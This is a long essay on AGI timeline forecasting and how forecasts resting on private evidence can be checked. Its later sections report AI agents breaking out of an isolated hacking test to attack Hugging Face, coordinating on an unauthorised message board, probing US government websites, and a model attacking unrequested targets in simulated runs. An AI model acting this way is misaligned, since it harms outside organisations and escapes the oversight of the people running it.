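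Seven years without AGI should by themselves have made short timelines a little less credible. Suppose an outsider in 2019 gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2039, spread evenly at 2.5 percentage points a year. By 2026, seven years without AGI have ruled out 17.5 of those points. Of the 82.5 points that remain, 32.5 fall before 2039, so the outsider should now put the chance of AGI by then at about 39%. Anyone who still says 50% or more must have learned something since 2019 that makes AGI look nearer.

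### How many lifetimes would it take?

The participants in 2019 also disagreed about the technology, though this got much less attention than the word "scam". They disagreed most clearly about an estimate in a preliminary document, almost certainly "Feasibility of Training an AGI using Deep Reinforcement Learning" by the Median Group, a small research group that included Taylor. AlphaZero had learned Go by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, playing against itself, and the document treated a human life as a much harder game. It gave a 99% probability that human-level AI would need more than 10,000 times as many training lifetimes as AlphaZero had needed games. Christiano put the probability nearer 50%.

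The version of AlphaZero that DeepMind described in December 2017 played about 21 million games of Go. Ten thousand times that is 210 billion lifetimes, nearly twice the number of people who have ever been born. If a lifetime of learning lasts 30 years and a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second (a common rough guess), the training would take about 2 × 10^35 calculations. That is around ten billion times the usual estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Someone 99% sure that AGI would need this much training would hardly expect it from deep learning by 2039, while someone only 50% sure could easily think it possible, and neither would need a corrupt motive to reach that view.

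AI companies then took a different route, training language models on text so that the models could start from what people had already worked out and written down. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 70 years takes in fewer than 800 million words, so Llama 3 was trained on roughly 15,000 lifetimes' worth of language.

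The comparison is loose, because reading text differs from living in the world, and because companies now add a great deal of trial-and-error training, mostly without publishing how much. Llama 3 also isn't AGI. But if a descendant of these models turns out to be AGI, the 99% figure will have been badly wrong, and it already looks much too confident. The Median Group warned readers not to treat the document as a rigorous estimate, which is hard to reconcile with 99% confidence.

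Taylor's public comments suggest she has not moved far from this position. In December 2023 a LessWrong user asked whether having a child was a good idea given how fast AI was advancing. Taylor answered in the thread, *Would you have a baby in 2024*, that she did not expect superintelligence within 30 years, by which she meant something that could build the machinery it runs on, grow fast and take over the solar system. This is a far more demanding standard than AGI, so she could be right even if AGI arrives in 2035. She also complained about people who copy Yudkowsky's views, directly or through others. Another user in the thread expected superintelligence in zero to five years.

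To explain her own reasons, she pointed to the Median Group's work from 2018. One of its models starts from a guess at the share of all AI discoveries that researchers have already made, and calculates how long the rest will take. The result depends heavily on the guess. If discoveries had come at a steady rate for 70 years and researchers had already made 60% of them, the rest would take another 47 years, compared with eight if they had made 90%.

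In the same discussion, Taylor also predicted that programming would probably not be entirely automated within 30 years. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. That is the company's own count, and people still decided what to build, so Taylor's prediction still holds. But most readers in 2023 would probably have expected it to look safer after two and a half years.

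### What became of deep learning's weaknesses

Taylor took most of her technical case from Marcus. In 2012 he complained that deep learning had trouble with causes and logical inference, and that it had no good way to acquire abstract ideas such as "sibling" or to combine knowledge of what objects are with knowledge of what they are for. In "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal" (2018) he added, among other things, that it needed too much data, coped badly with situations unlike its training, and could not be fully trusted. Some of these seven criticisms have held up much better than others.

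Logical inference is the clearest example of a weakness researchers have overcome. The research group Epoch AI maintains a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath. When it launched the hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the set in between and cut it from 50 problems to 43, but those changes are too small to account for the increase. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many included proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

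Marcus could fairly reply that a language model which writes programs, runs them and submits its proofs to a checker is more than deep learning alone, and is arguably the kind of mixture he had in mind. If so, he was right about the architecture. Even then, long timelines wouldn't follow, because the missing parts turned out to be fairly easy to add.

Models have also overcome the trouble with abstract ideas that people already have, such as "sibling". Researchers still dispute whether models can form new concepts, and Tsvi argues that they don't do it as children do. Models' knowledge of objects has improved but is still a weakness. A model can explain what a colander is for and suggest a substitute, but using one is harder than explaining it, and Taylor noted in 2023 that household robots still could not wash dishes well.

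AI systems have improved at coping with unfamiliar situations faster than almost anyone expected. The ARC Prize Foundation builds puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. In its newest set, ARC-AGI-3, the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by experiment. People can solve every puzzle in the set. The best model scored 0.5% when the foundation released it in March 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. Astra reached 99.9% the same day when the foundation ran it with software OpenAI designed to manage the information available to the model during a long game. The foundation considers 62.7% the fair score for comparing companies, and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. This weakness is therefore much reduced, though how much remains depends on how much help the model is allowed.

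Results like these have repeatedly contradicted sceptics' expectations. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a forecast from 2025, cited models' poor results on ARC-AGI-2, the previous set of puzzles, as part of its evidence. Within about a year, models had largely solved those puzzles, so that evidence no longer supports the forecast, though the forecast can still come true. The sceptic who wrote it did tell a commenter that the puzzles were not a perfect measure of intelligence.

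Causal reasoning is harder to judge. A model that fixes a broken program has to work out which line caused the failure, and models now do this routinely. Research is a harder test because nobody knows the answer beforehand. Kirgis and colleagues reported in July 2026 that AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) had done all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but that the scientists who posed them rejected both results. These are only two cases, but they suggest that models are still weak at causal reasoning, though less so than before.

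The other two complaints still stand. These systems need a lot of data. Llama 3 was trained on 15,000 lifetimes of language, although a trained model can pick up a new task from a few examples. Nobody can fully trust these systems, either. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that when OpenAI's agents succeeded at tasks of four to eight hours, a person still had to step in more than half the time.

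### Could an AI act strategically for a month?

Taylor's own test was strategic action over about a month. The closest measurement is the "time horizon" estimated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart that May.

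A working month is about 167 hours. The number of doublings needed to get there from 16 hours is

log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4

Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimate that horizons double about every four months. At that rate, 3.4 doublings take 13 to 14 months. METR evaluated the model in March 2026, so AI would reach a one-month horizon in the spring of 2027. The same 3.4 doublings would take about ten months at METR's own January estimate of one doubling every 89 days, and two years at the slower pace of 2019 to 2025, about seven months per doubling. All three rates put the one-month horizon more than a decade before 2039.

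The starting point is unreliable. METR warns against trusting any measurement above 16 hours because it has too few tasks that long. The true horizon may be well above 16 hours, which would bring the date forward, or the trend may change beyond the range METR can measure. The horizon is also the task length at which a model succeeds only half the time, and an employer would expect a higher success rate from someone doing month-long projects.

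A more serious difficulty is that METR mostly sets software tasks, with a clear goal and a way to check the result. A person who spends a month on a strategy has to deal with rivals who react, colleagues who change their minds, and goals that turn out to be mistaken. A horizon of 167 hours would mean that a model can do a job that takes a programmer a month, perhaps in an afternoon, but it would not show that the model can pursue a plan for four weeks as circumstances change.

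A few experiments test this more directly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes simulated vending-machine businesses, a group of AI agents that organise live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It calls these experiments odd, but the best attempts so far to measure how much worse AI is at messy work than at clean work. It lists the nature of that gap as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

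Grimmer evidence became public after 80,000 Hours recorded that review. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what should have been an isolated test of their hacking skills. METR's investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. This comes closer to Taylor's test than any benchmark does, because the agents coordinated against a real organisation that did not want them to succeed. However, the attack lasted only three days, and hacking is the sort of work that models do best.

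### What forecasters say now

Forecasts for AGI still differ by more than twenty years, though some of the difference is about what counts.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts at the AI Futures Project are among the earlier ones. In April 2026 the project estimated that METR's horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach one month within about 15 months of the Mythos measurement. Altman went further, saying in August that OpenAI would have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Jack Clark, now at Anthropic, gave his odds in May for a more specific event, The Decoder reported. The forecasting site Metaculus combines predictions from well over a thousand people on each of two questions with long written conditions.

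| Forecaster, 2026 | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | An AI builds its own successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a conversation test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and masters an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a much harder conversation test and expert-level tests, and can assemble a model car | October 2032 |
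| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats the top tenth of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical | 2047, if it happens this century |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if it happens this century |

Many of the same people probably answered both Metaculus questions, so the four-year gap between the two dates mostly reflects the different definitions. The institute's date is also affected by its condition that AGI does arrive. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Someone who gave that answer, and 2050 as the median if AGI does arrive, gives a 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, chance of AGI by 2050, so their unconditional median is later than 2050.

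But definitions can't account for everything. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In a series on AI and computing power, Ord expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027, which would weaken every forecast that extends METR's curve in a straight line.

The typical forecast has also moved back and forth. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, short timelines spread after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) in late 2024. Scepticism followed in 2025, and in early 2026 many experts suddenly predicted an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development. 80,000 Hours argues that throughout this period AI had "neither gone to the moon nor has it hit a wall", but had become slightly more useful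 every month. If that is right, opinion changed much more than the technology did, and deference may be part of the reason.

### Would an accurate date vindicate anyone?

If AGI arrives in 2034, the organisation that Taylor criticised will have been right about the date. This would not show that it was honest, though many people will conclude that it was. An organisation that would have announced a near date whatever the evidence would also have been right.

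An accurate forecast may reveal little about whether the forecaster was biased, as an example with made-up numbers illustrates. Suppose a careful forecaster has a 0.7 probability of announcing that AGI will arrive within 20 years if that is true, and a 0.3 probability if it is false, while a forecaster led by fundraising has a 0.95 probability of announcing it either way. An outsider hears the announcement and starts with even odds on which kind of forecaster made it. If AGI then arrives on time, the odds that the fundraising-led forecaster made it rise by a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.7, to a probability of about 58%, so the accurate forecast makes bias slightly more likely. If AGI doesn't arrive on time, the factor is 0.95 ÷ 0.3 and the probability rises to 76%.

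A missed date is some evidence of bias, but far from proof. An honest forecaster who gives AGI by 2039 a 60% chance also sees a 40% chance that it won't arrive by then. The arrival date also depends on what people decide to do, as Taylor pointed out in 2019. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. If pauses like this spread and last, AGI might arrive late partly because the people who expected it early had alarmed others.

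Forecasters can also be right for reasons that have little to do with the result. MIRI's staff moved their dates earlier in 2017, but Bensinger recalls that they didn't foresee the GPT models. If language models lead to AGI by 2035, MIRI will have named about the right decade while expecting a different route to AGI. It would deserve some credit, because its general sense that few obstacles remained would have been correct and useful, but it would deserve more if it had explained why. One of the two people in Tsvi's dialogue admits that his median shifts with whoever he last talked to. If his friends are well informed, his date may be accurate, but he would be adding almost no information of his own.

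Taylor's account of fundraising and secrecy could likewise be correct even if AGI arrives next year, and if AGI hasn't arrived by 2039, that won't show that anyone ran a scam. But she interpreted the social evidence on the premise that the technical case for near AGI was weak. That case is much stronger now than it looked to her in 2019, which makes it more likely that some of the frightened, secretive people she described had noticed something real.

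## How can a forecast be held to account when its evidence is private?

Someone who is told that AGI is near, but not why, has to decide how much to believe before anyone has checked the claim. In the 2019 thread, Christiano advised relying mostly on public information. This advice is supported by Alexander's general rule that evidence you would expect to see under either hypothesis should not change your mind. Some people would say they have secrets if the field had strong secret evidence for early AGI, but some would also say so if the field were full of worried people who overrate their own ideas.

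The rule also counts against some of Taylor's evidence. AI researchers need money whether or not AGI is near, so their need for money isn't evidence either way.

A claim to have secret evidence deserves some weight, because organisations with strong evidence and those without it are seldom equally likely to make that claim. An outsider might think there is a 20% chance that an organisation has strong hidden evidence, and that it is twice as likely to claim secret reasons if it does than if it doesn't. Her odds start at 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. The claim doubles them to 0.5, which is a probability of 33%. Then somebody she trusts examines the evidence and confirms that it is strong. If this person would confirm strong evidence 90% of the time and weak evidence 20% of the time, the confirmation multiplies her odds by 4.5, to 2.25, which is a probability of 69%.

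Her main question is when AGI will arrive. Suppose she would put the chance of AGI by 2039 at 60% if she knew the hidden evidence was strong, and at 35% if she knew it was weak.

| What the outsider has learned | Chance that the hidden evidence is strong | Chance of AGI by 2039 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 40% |
| The organisation claims secret reasons | 33% | 43% |
| The person she trusts then confirms that they are strong | 69% | 52% |
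| The person she trusts declines to confirm it | 6% | 36% |
| Someone who would confirm weak evidence 60% of the time confirms it instead | 43% | 46% |

The claim alone moves her date estimate by only three percentage points, so she would lose very little by following Christiano's advice. She would lose more if the private evidence might be decisive. If strong evidence would raise her estimate to 95% instead of 60%, the claim alone would raise it from 47% to 55%.

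### An arbiter whom both sides trust

The person who checks the evidence in this example plays the role of the trusted arbiter Taylor proposed in the thread. Both sides would have to trust the arbiter, who would see the withheld evidence and report how strong it was without revealing it.

Vaniver doubted that suitable arbiters exist. The doubt is understandable, because an arbiter has to understand AI well enough to judge a new technical argument, has to keep a dangerous secret, and should have nothing to gain from the answer. In 2019 many people with the necessary knowledge worked for the laboratories or the safety institutes, or hoped to. If the organisation picks a sympathetic friend, as in the last row of the table, his confirmation is worth much less, even if he is sincere.

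Several arbiters help only if they reach their opinions separately. A second independent confirmation would raise the outsider's confidence from 69% to 91%, while a second arbiter who trusts the first would add nothing. Even good arbiters may disagree, as Fermi and Szilard did about the same uranium experiments.

In certain British national security cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees evidence that the government keeps from the person it is accusing. The advocate challenges the evidence on that person's behalf, but generally can't discuss it with them. An AI organisation could likewise show its reasons for a forecast to a known sceptic, whose job would be to challenge them. The sceptic's verdict would be more convincing than a neutral person's, since a sceptic who came away worried would probably have found good reason to be.

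Tomáš Gavenčiak, another commenter, feared that confirming a secret could itself spread the hazard. If a respected researcher acting as arbiter announces that an organisation has excellent hidden reasons to expect AGI soon, rival laboratories learn that there is something to look for, and they learn more if the arbiter is widely trusted. This is a serious objection to public confirmation, but much less serious if the arbiter reports privately to a donor deciding whether to fund the organisation. An organisation that has already said publicly that it has secret reasons also can't reasonably refuse an arbiter for fear of revealing that they exist.

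### Publishing the probabilities without the secret

Ngo's proposal, split disclosure, doesn't require a third party. Forecasters would publish their probabilities and say how much these depend on reasons they can share and how much on reasons they can't. For example, a forecaster might say she starts from a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, public evidence raises it to 35%, and private evidence raises it to 60%. The outsider in the table could get the 35% and 60% figures from such a statement.

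The forecaster's odds rise from 0.25 to 0.54 on the public evidence, a factor of about 2.2, and then to 1.5 on the private evidence, a factor of about 2.8. Critics can examine the first step in detail. If they find that the public evidence is worthless, anyone who still trusts her about the private evidence can apply the second factor to the original odds and get a probability of 41%. Without the split, readers would have only her final 60% and couldn't tell how far to lower it.

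The main weakness of the split is that forecasters may not know why they believe what they do. A forecaster who has spent years among colleagues with short timelines may count those colleagues' confidence as private evidence, or attribute its influence to her own reading of public papers. She should give a third figure for deference, as required by Clarke's proposal that forecasters explain how they arrived at a date. The split also remains open to Gavenčiak's objection, since rivals can infer from a factor of 2.8 roughly how important the forecaster thinks her secret is.

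A related problem is that people can later claim to have had better reasons than they did, and cryptography could help with this. A forecaster can write down her secret reasons, add some random characters, and run the document through a hash function, a program that turns any text into a short code. She then publishes the code. Nobody can work out the document from it, but if she releases the document in ten years, anyone can run the same program and check that she hasn't changed a word. She could cheat by publishing codes for several contradictory documents and releasing only the document that turned out to be right, so she should also say how many codes she has published. Knowledge of the private beliefs of 2017 now depends heavily on memory, so it would have been useful to record them this way.

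### Bets

Bets can test a forecaster whose reasons are secret, because the two sides need only an event, a deadline and odds. Christiano offered to bet on Taylor's 73% figure, though that bet concerned a survey result.

Christiano made such a test with Yudkowsky in 2022. They disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve, so they looked for an earlier event to which they gave different probabilities, and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would be good enough for a gold medal at any of the contests up to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced gold-medal scores. Yudkowsky had given that result at least twice the probability Christiano had, so someone who had trusted them equally should have moved to at least two to one in Yudkowsky's favour. If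 no AI had succeeded, the same person's confidence in Christiano would have risen from 50% to about 52%.

The calculation uses only the two probabilities, so it would have worked just as well if Yudkowsky had kept his reasons secret. But one result is weak evidence for or against a general view of AI, and even weaker evidence about a date for AGI. Forecasters would have to make many such predictions before anyone could tell skill from luck.

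Bets on the final outcome are much harder to arrange. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Caplan had to pay first because Yudkowsky could not collect if the world had ended. The terms show much less about Yudkowsky's beliefs than they seem to, because he also had the use of $100 for 13 years. If the money earned nothing above inflation, the bet would be worth taking only if he thought the end of the world at least 50% likely. If he could earn 5% a year above inflation, the money would grow to $189, and the bet would be worth taking at any probability above about 6%. At 3% a year, he would need about 27%.

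Even if AGI doesn't end the world, someone who expects it to transform the economy may not care much about winning a $1,000 bet in 2039. Sceptics may also be reluctant to bet against secret evidence. If the unnamed organisation eagerly offered to bet that AGI would arrive by 2039, a sceptic might worry that it really did know something. A sceptic who refused for that reason would be partly conceding that the evidence is good.

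Bets work best on events a year or two away, between people who agree on what would count as winning. They also discourage vague claims, because outsiders have good reason to give less weight to a view if its holder refuses to name any observable event that would count against it.

### Asking researchers what they fear to say

Alexander suggested a survey that would test the field instead of an individual forecast. He wanted to ask AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying, because Taylor and Christiano had such different impressions of which opinions the field punished.

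Zhang and colleagues collected useful forecasts from researchers in late 2019, but these can't show whether the researchers would repeat them to a head of department or a donor. Alexander's survey would need to cover both how comfortable researchers would be telling their colleagues that AGI will probably arrive within 20 years and how comfortable they would be saying that it almost certainly won't.

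People who are afraid to state an opinion may also be afraid to admit it in a survey. Pollsters have a standard method for this. They ask each researcher whether they are hiding their opinion and have them toss a coin in private. The researcher answers "yes" if it lands heads and truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" doesn't show that a researcher is hiding an opinion, since the coin could have caused it. If 65% of the answers are "yes", the coin accounts for 50 points, and the other 15 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 30% of researchers are hiding their opinion. With 300 respondents, the margin of error on that estimate is about 11 points either way, roughly twice that of a direct question.

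Such a result could have settled much of the argument between Taylor and Christiano about who was under pressure. If 30% of academics were hiding short timelines and only 5% were hiding long ones, academics' published forecasts would probably put human-level AI later than they really expected it. But their sincere beliefs could still be wrong, and nobody would learn anything from the survey about the unnamed organisation's secret.

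### What forecasters published after 2019

Some of this happened piecemeal. In August 2020 LessWrong hosted "Forecasting Thread: AI Timelines", in which users posted curves showing how likely they thought AGI was by each year, often with a short explanation. Metaculus opened its two questions on general AI the same year. These efforts carried out only the first half of Ngo's proposal, because people published their probabilities but rarely said how much they relied on private evidence. Readers also couldn't tell how many forecasters had copied each other.

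Published probability curves let readers score forecasters, though slowly. Suppose one user gave AGI a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2025 and another gave it 2%. AGI didn't arrive, which favours the second user by a factor of only 0.98 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.15.

*AI 2027* went much further in 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote it with three others, including Alexander, who had objected to Taylor's title six years earlier. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI until 2024, so readers could reasonably wonder whether he knew things he couldn't publish. But alongside the story, the team released a model of when AI would become a superhuman programmer, including its assumptions and code, so anyone could run it and change the numbers.

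In June 2025 titotal, the same pseudonymous writer who had commented on the survey of safety leaders, published "A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models". One complaint was about an assumption in a version of the model that extended METR's time horizon. In this version, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes time T, an endless series of doublings, counting the first, takes a total of

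T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

If the first doubling takes five months, AI reaches a horizon of any length within 50 months. The starting point hardly matters, because ten doublings take about 33 months and forty take about 49. A model whose horizon started a billion times shorter would reach the same length less than a year and a half later. titotal thought this was a sign that the early date came from the assumption and not the data.

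titotal also found places where the code did not match the written description. Lifland thanked titotal for the work and accepted some of the corrections, though he and Kokotajlo still defended the idea that growth might accelerate. An outsider with no access to OpenAI had found mistakes in a forecast led by one of its former employees. This is the sort of correction that Taylor said secrecy prevents, and it took about ten weeks.

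The published model still relies on private judgement. The 10% was a guess, and readers can see how much depends on it but can't tell whether Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI made him more inclined to believe it. The authors also adjusted their final dates for considerations outside the model.

Early in 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They judged that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the descriptive predictions were on track. If everything continued at 65% of that pace, an event that the scenario placed 24 months after publication would come after about 37 months. People who grade their own predictions may be too generous, especially with descriptions such as "agents are useful but unreliable". But these predictions are public and dated, so a critic who disagrees with the grades can assign different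 ones, which nobody can do for the unnamed organisation.

### What the laboratories say about themselves

By 2026 the most important private evidence was probably inside the AI companies, and only they have the full records. If AI is already doing much of the work of improving AI, progress could accelerate before outsiders notice.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in "Research acceleration" that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both announcements resemble split disclosure, because the companies published a number or a verdict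 but kept most of the evidence private.

Anthropic acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings. Those models may credit Claude with too much, but a constant tendency to do so can't explain the increase. If the rating model had wrongly credited Claude with even 5% of the projects that people led, February's figure would have been close to 5% or higher, not below 1%. So if Anthropic used the same method in both months, most of the increase reflects some real change in how its staff work. Outsiders can't check whether the method stayed the same, how much a person has to do before Claude is no longer leading, or whether the projects Claude leads matter as much as the others.

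Impressive figures can help both companies raise money from investors, but they can also hurt the companies by alarming regulators. Outside tests are a useful check. In one by Kirgis and colleagues, for example, scientists rejected the agents' results. But such tests can't show how a company's unreleased models perform on its own projects.

Outside evaluators working within the companies could check more of this private evidence. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such evaluators in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and committed Anthropic to accepting them whatever other companies did. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match the commitment. On 29 September six technology companies signed a White House accord that includes an external auditor, but the accord is voluntary.

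This is the closest anyone has come to Taylor's trusted arbiter, and there is already some evidence that the idea can work. Outside investigators from METR studied the behaviour and reasoning of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, and published findings unflattering to OpenAI. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web (September 2026), the institute reported that the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs. Evaluators who publish unwelcome results are more believable when they report good ones. Vaniver's doubt was fair in 2019, but by 2026 companies would let in at least a few organisations that many outsiders would believe.

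The pledges are only weeks old, and a lot depends on the details. An evaluator whom the company chooses, pays and can dismiss is closer to the sympathetic friend in the table. If the company can veto publication, it could suppress bad reports, and the only warning would be the lack of a report. Amodei also proposed embedded evaluators as part of a plan to control the pace of AI development, not to check anyone's date for AGI. Evaluators could confirm how much research Claude leads, for instance, but a forecast also depends on how long the trend will last, and there are no records of that to inspect.

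Gavenčiak's objection applies here too. If a respected evaluator confirms that AI is speeding up one company's research, every competitor has a stronger reason to try the same. This may matter less in 2026 than it would have in 2019, because the companies have already announced such speedups themselves.

### How LessWrong judged the accusation

LessWrong users reconsidered Taylor's essay in the site's yearly review, in which they look back at posts that are at least a year old. Pace nominated it although he found the argument weak, and Vaniver nominated it although he still stood by his objections. The user orthonormal and Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviewed many of that year's posts, also took part.

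The vote took place in January 2021. According to *2019 Review*, the announcement of the results, 88 people voted on 116 posts. It lists the top 15 as ranked by the 61 voters with at least 1,000 karma, the points users earn when others like their contributions. Taylor's essay is not on that list, nor is it in the table of contents in *Book Launch*, which introduced *The Engines of Cognition*, the set of books LessWrong made from the most highly rated posts. Pace led the book project.

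Voters were ranking posts, not deciding whether AI timelines were biased. A post needed two nominations and a review to reach the ballot, so even the lowest-ranked posts had supporters, and one commenter thought the bottom of the list was still excellent. Some voters said they hadn't scored many posts about AI alignment because they couldn't judge them well. But another commenter found that posts about AI had received about as many votes as the others, so these abstentions probably don't explain the low ranking of Taylor's essay.

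Voters rewarded other writers who raised her general concerns without accusing anyone. Davis came ninth with "Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her", an essay about how someone who reports only the coin tosses that land heads can mislead people without saying anything false. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, came fifteenth with "Yes Requires the Possibility of No", which argues that a "yes" carries no information if the person could not have said "no". Both essays are in the books' volume on incentives, along with "Unconscious Economics" by Jacob Lagerros, which explains how incentives can shape behavior even if nobody consciously follows them.
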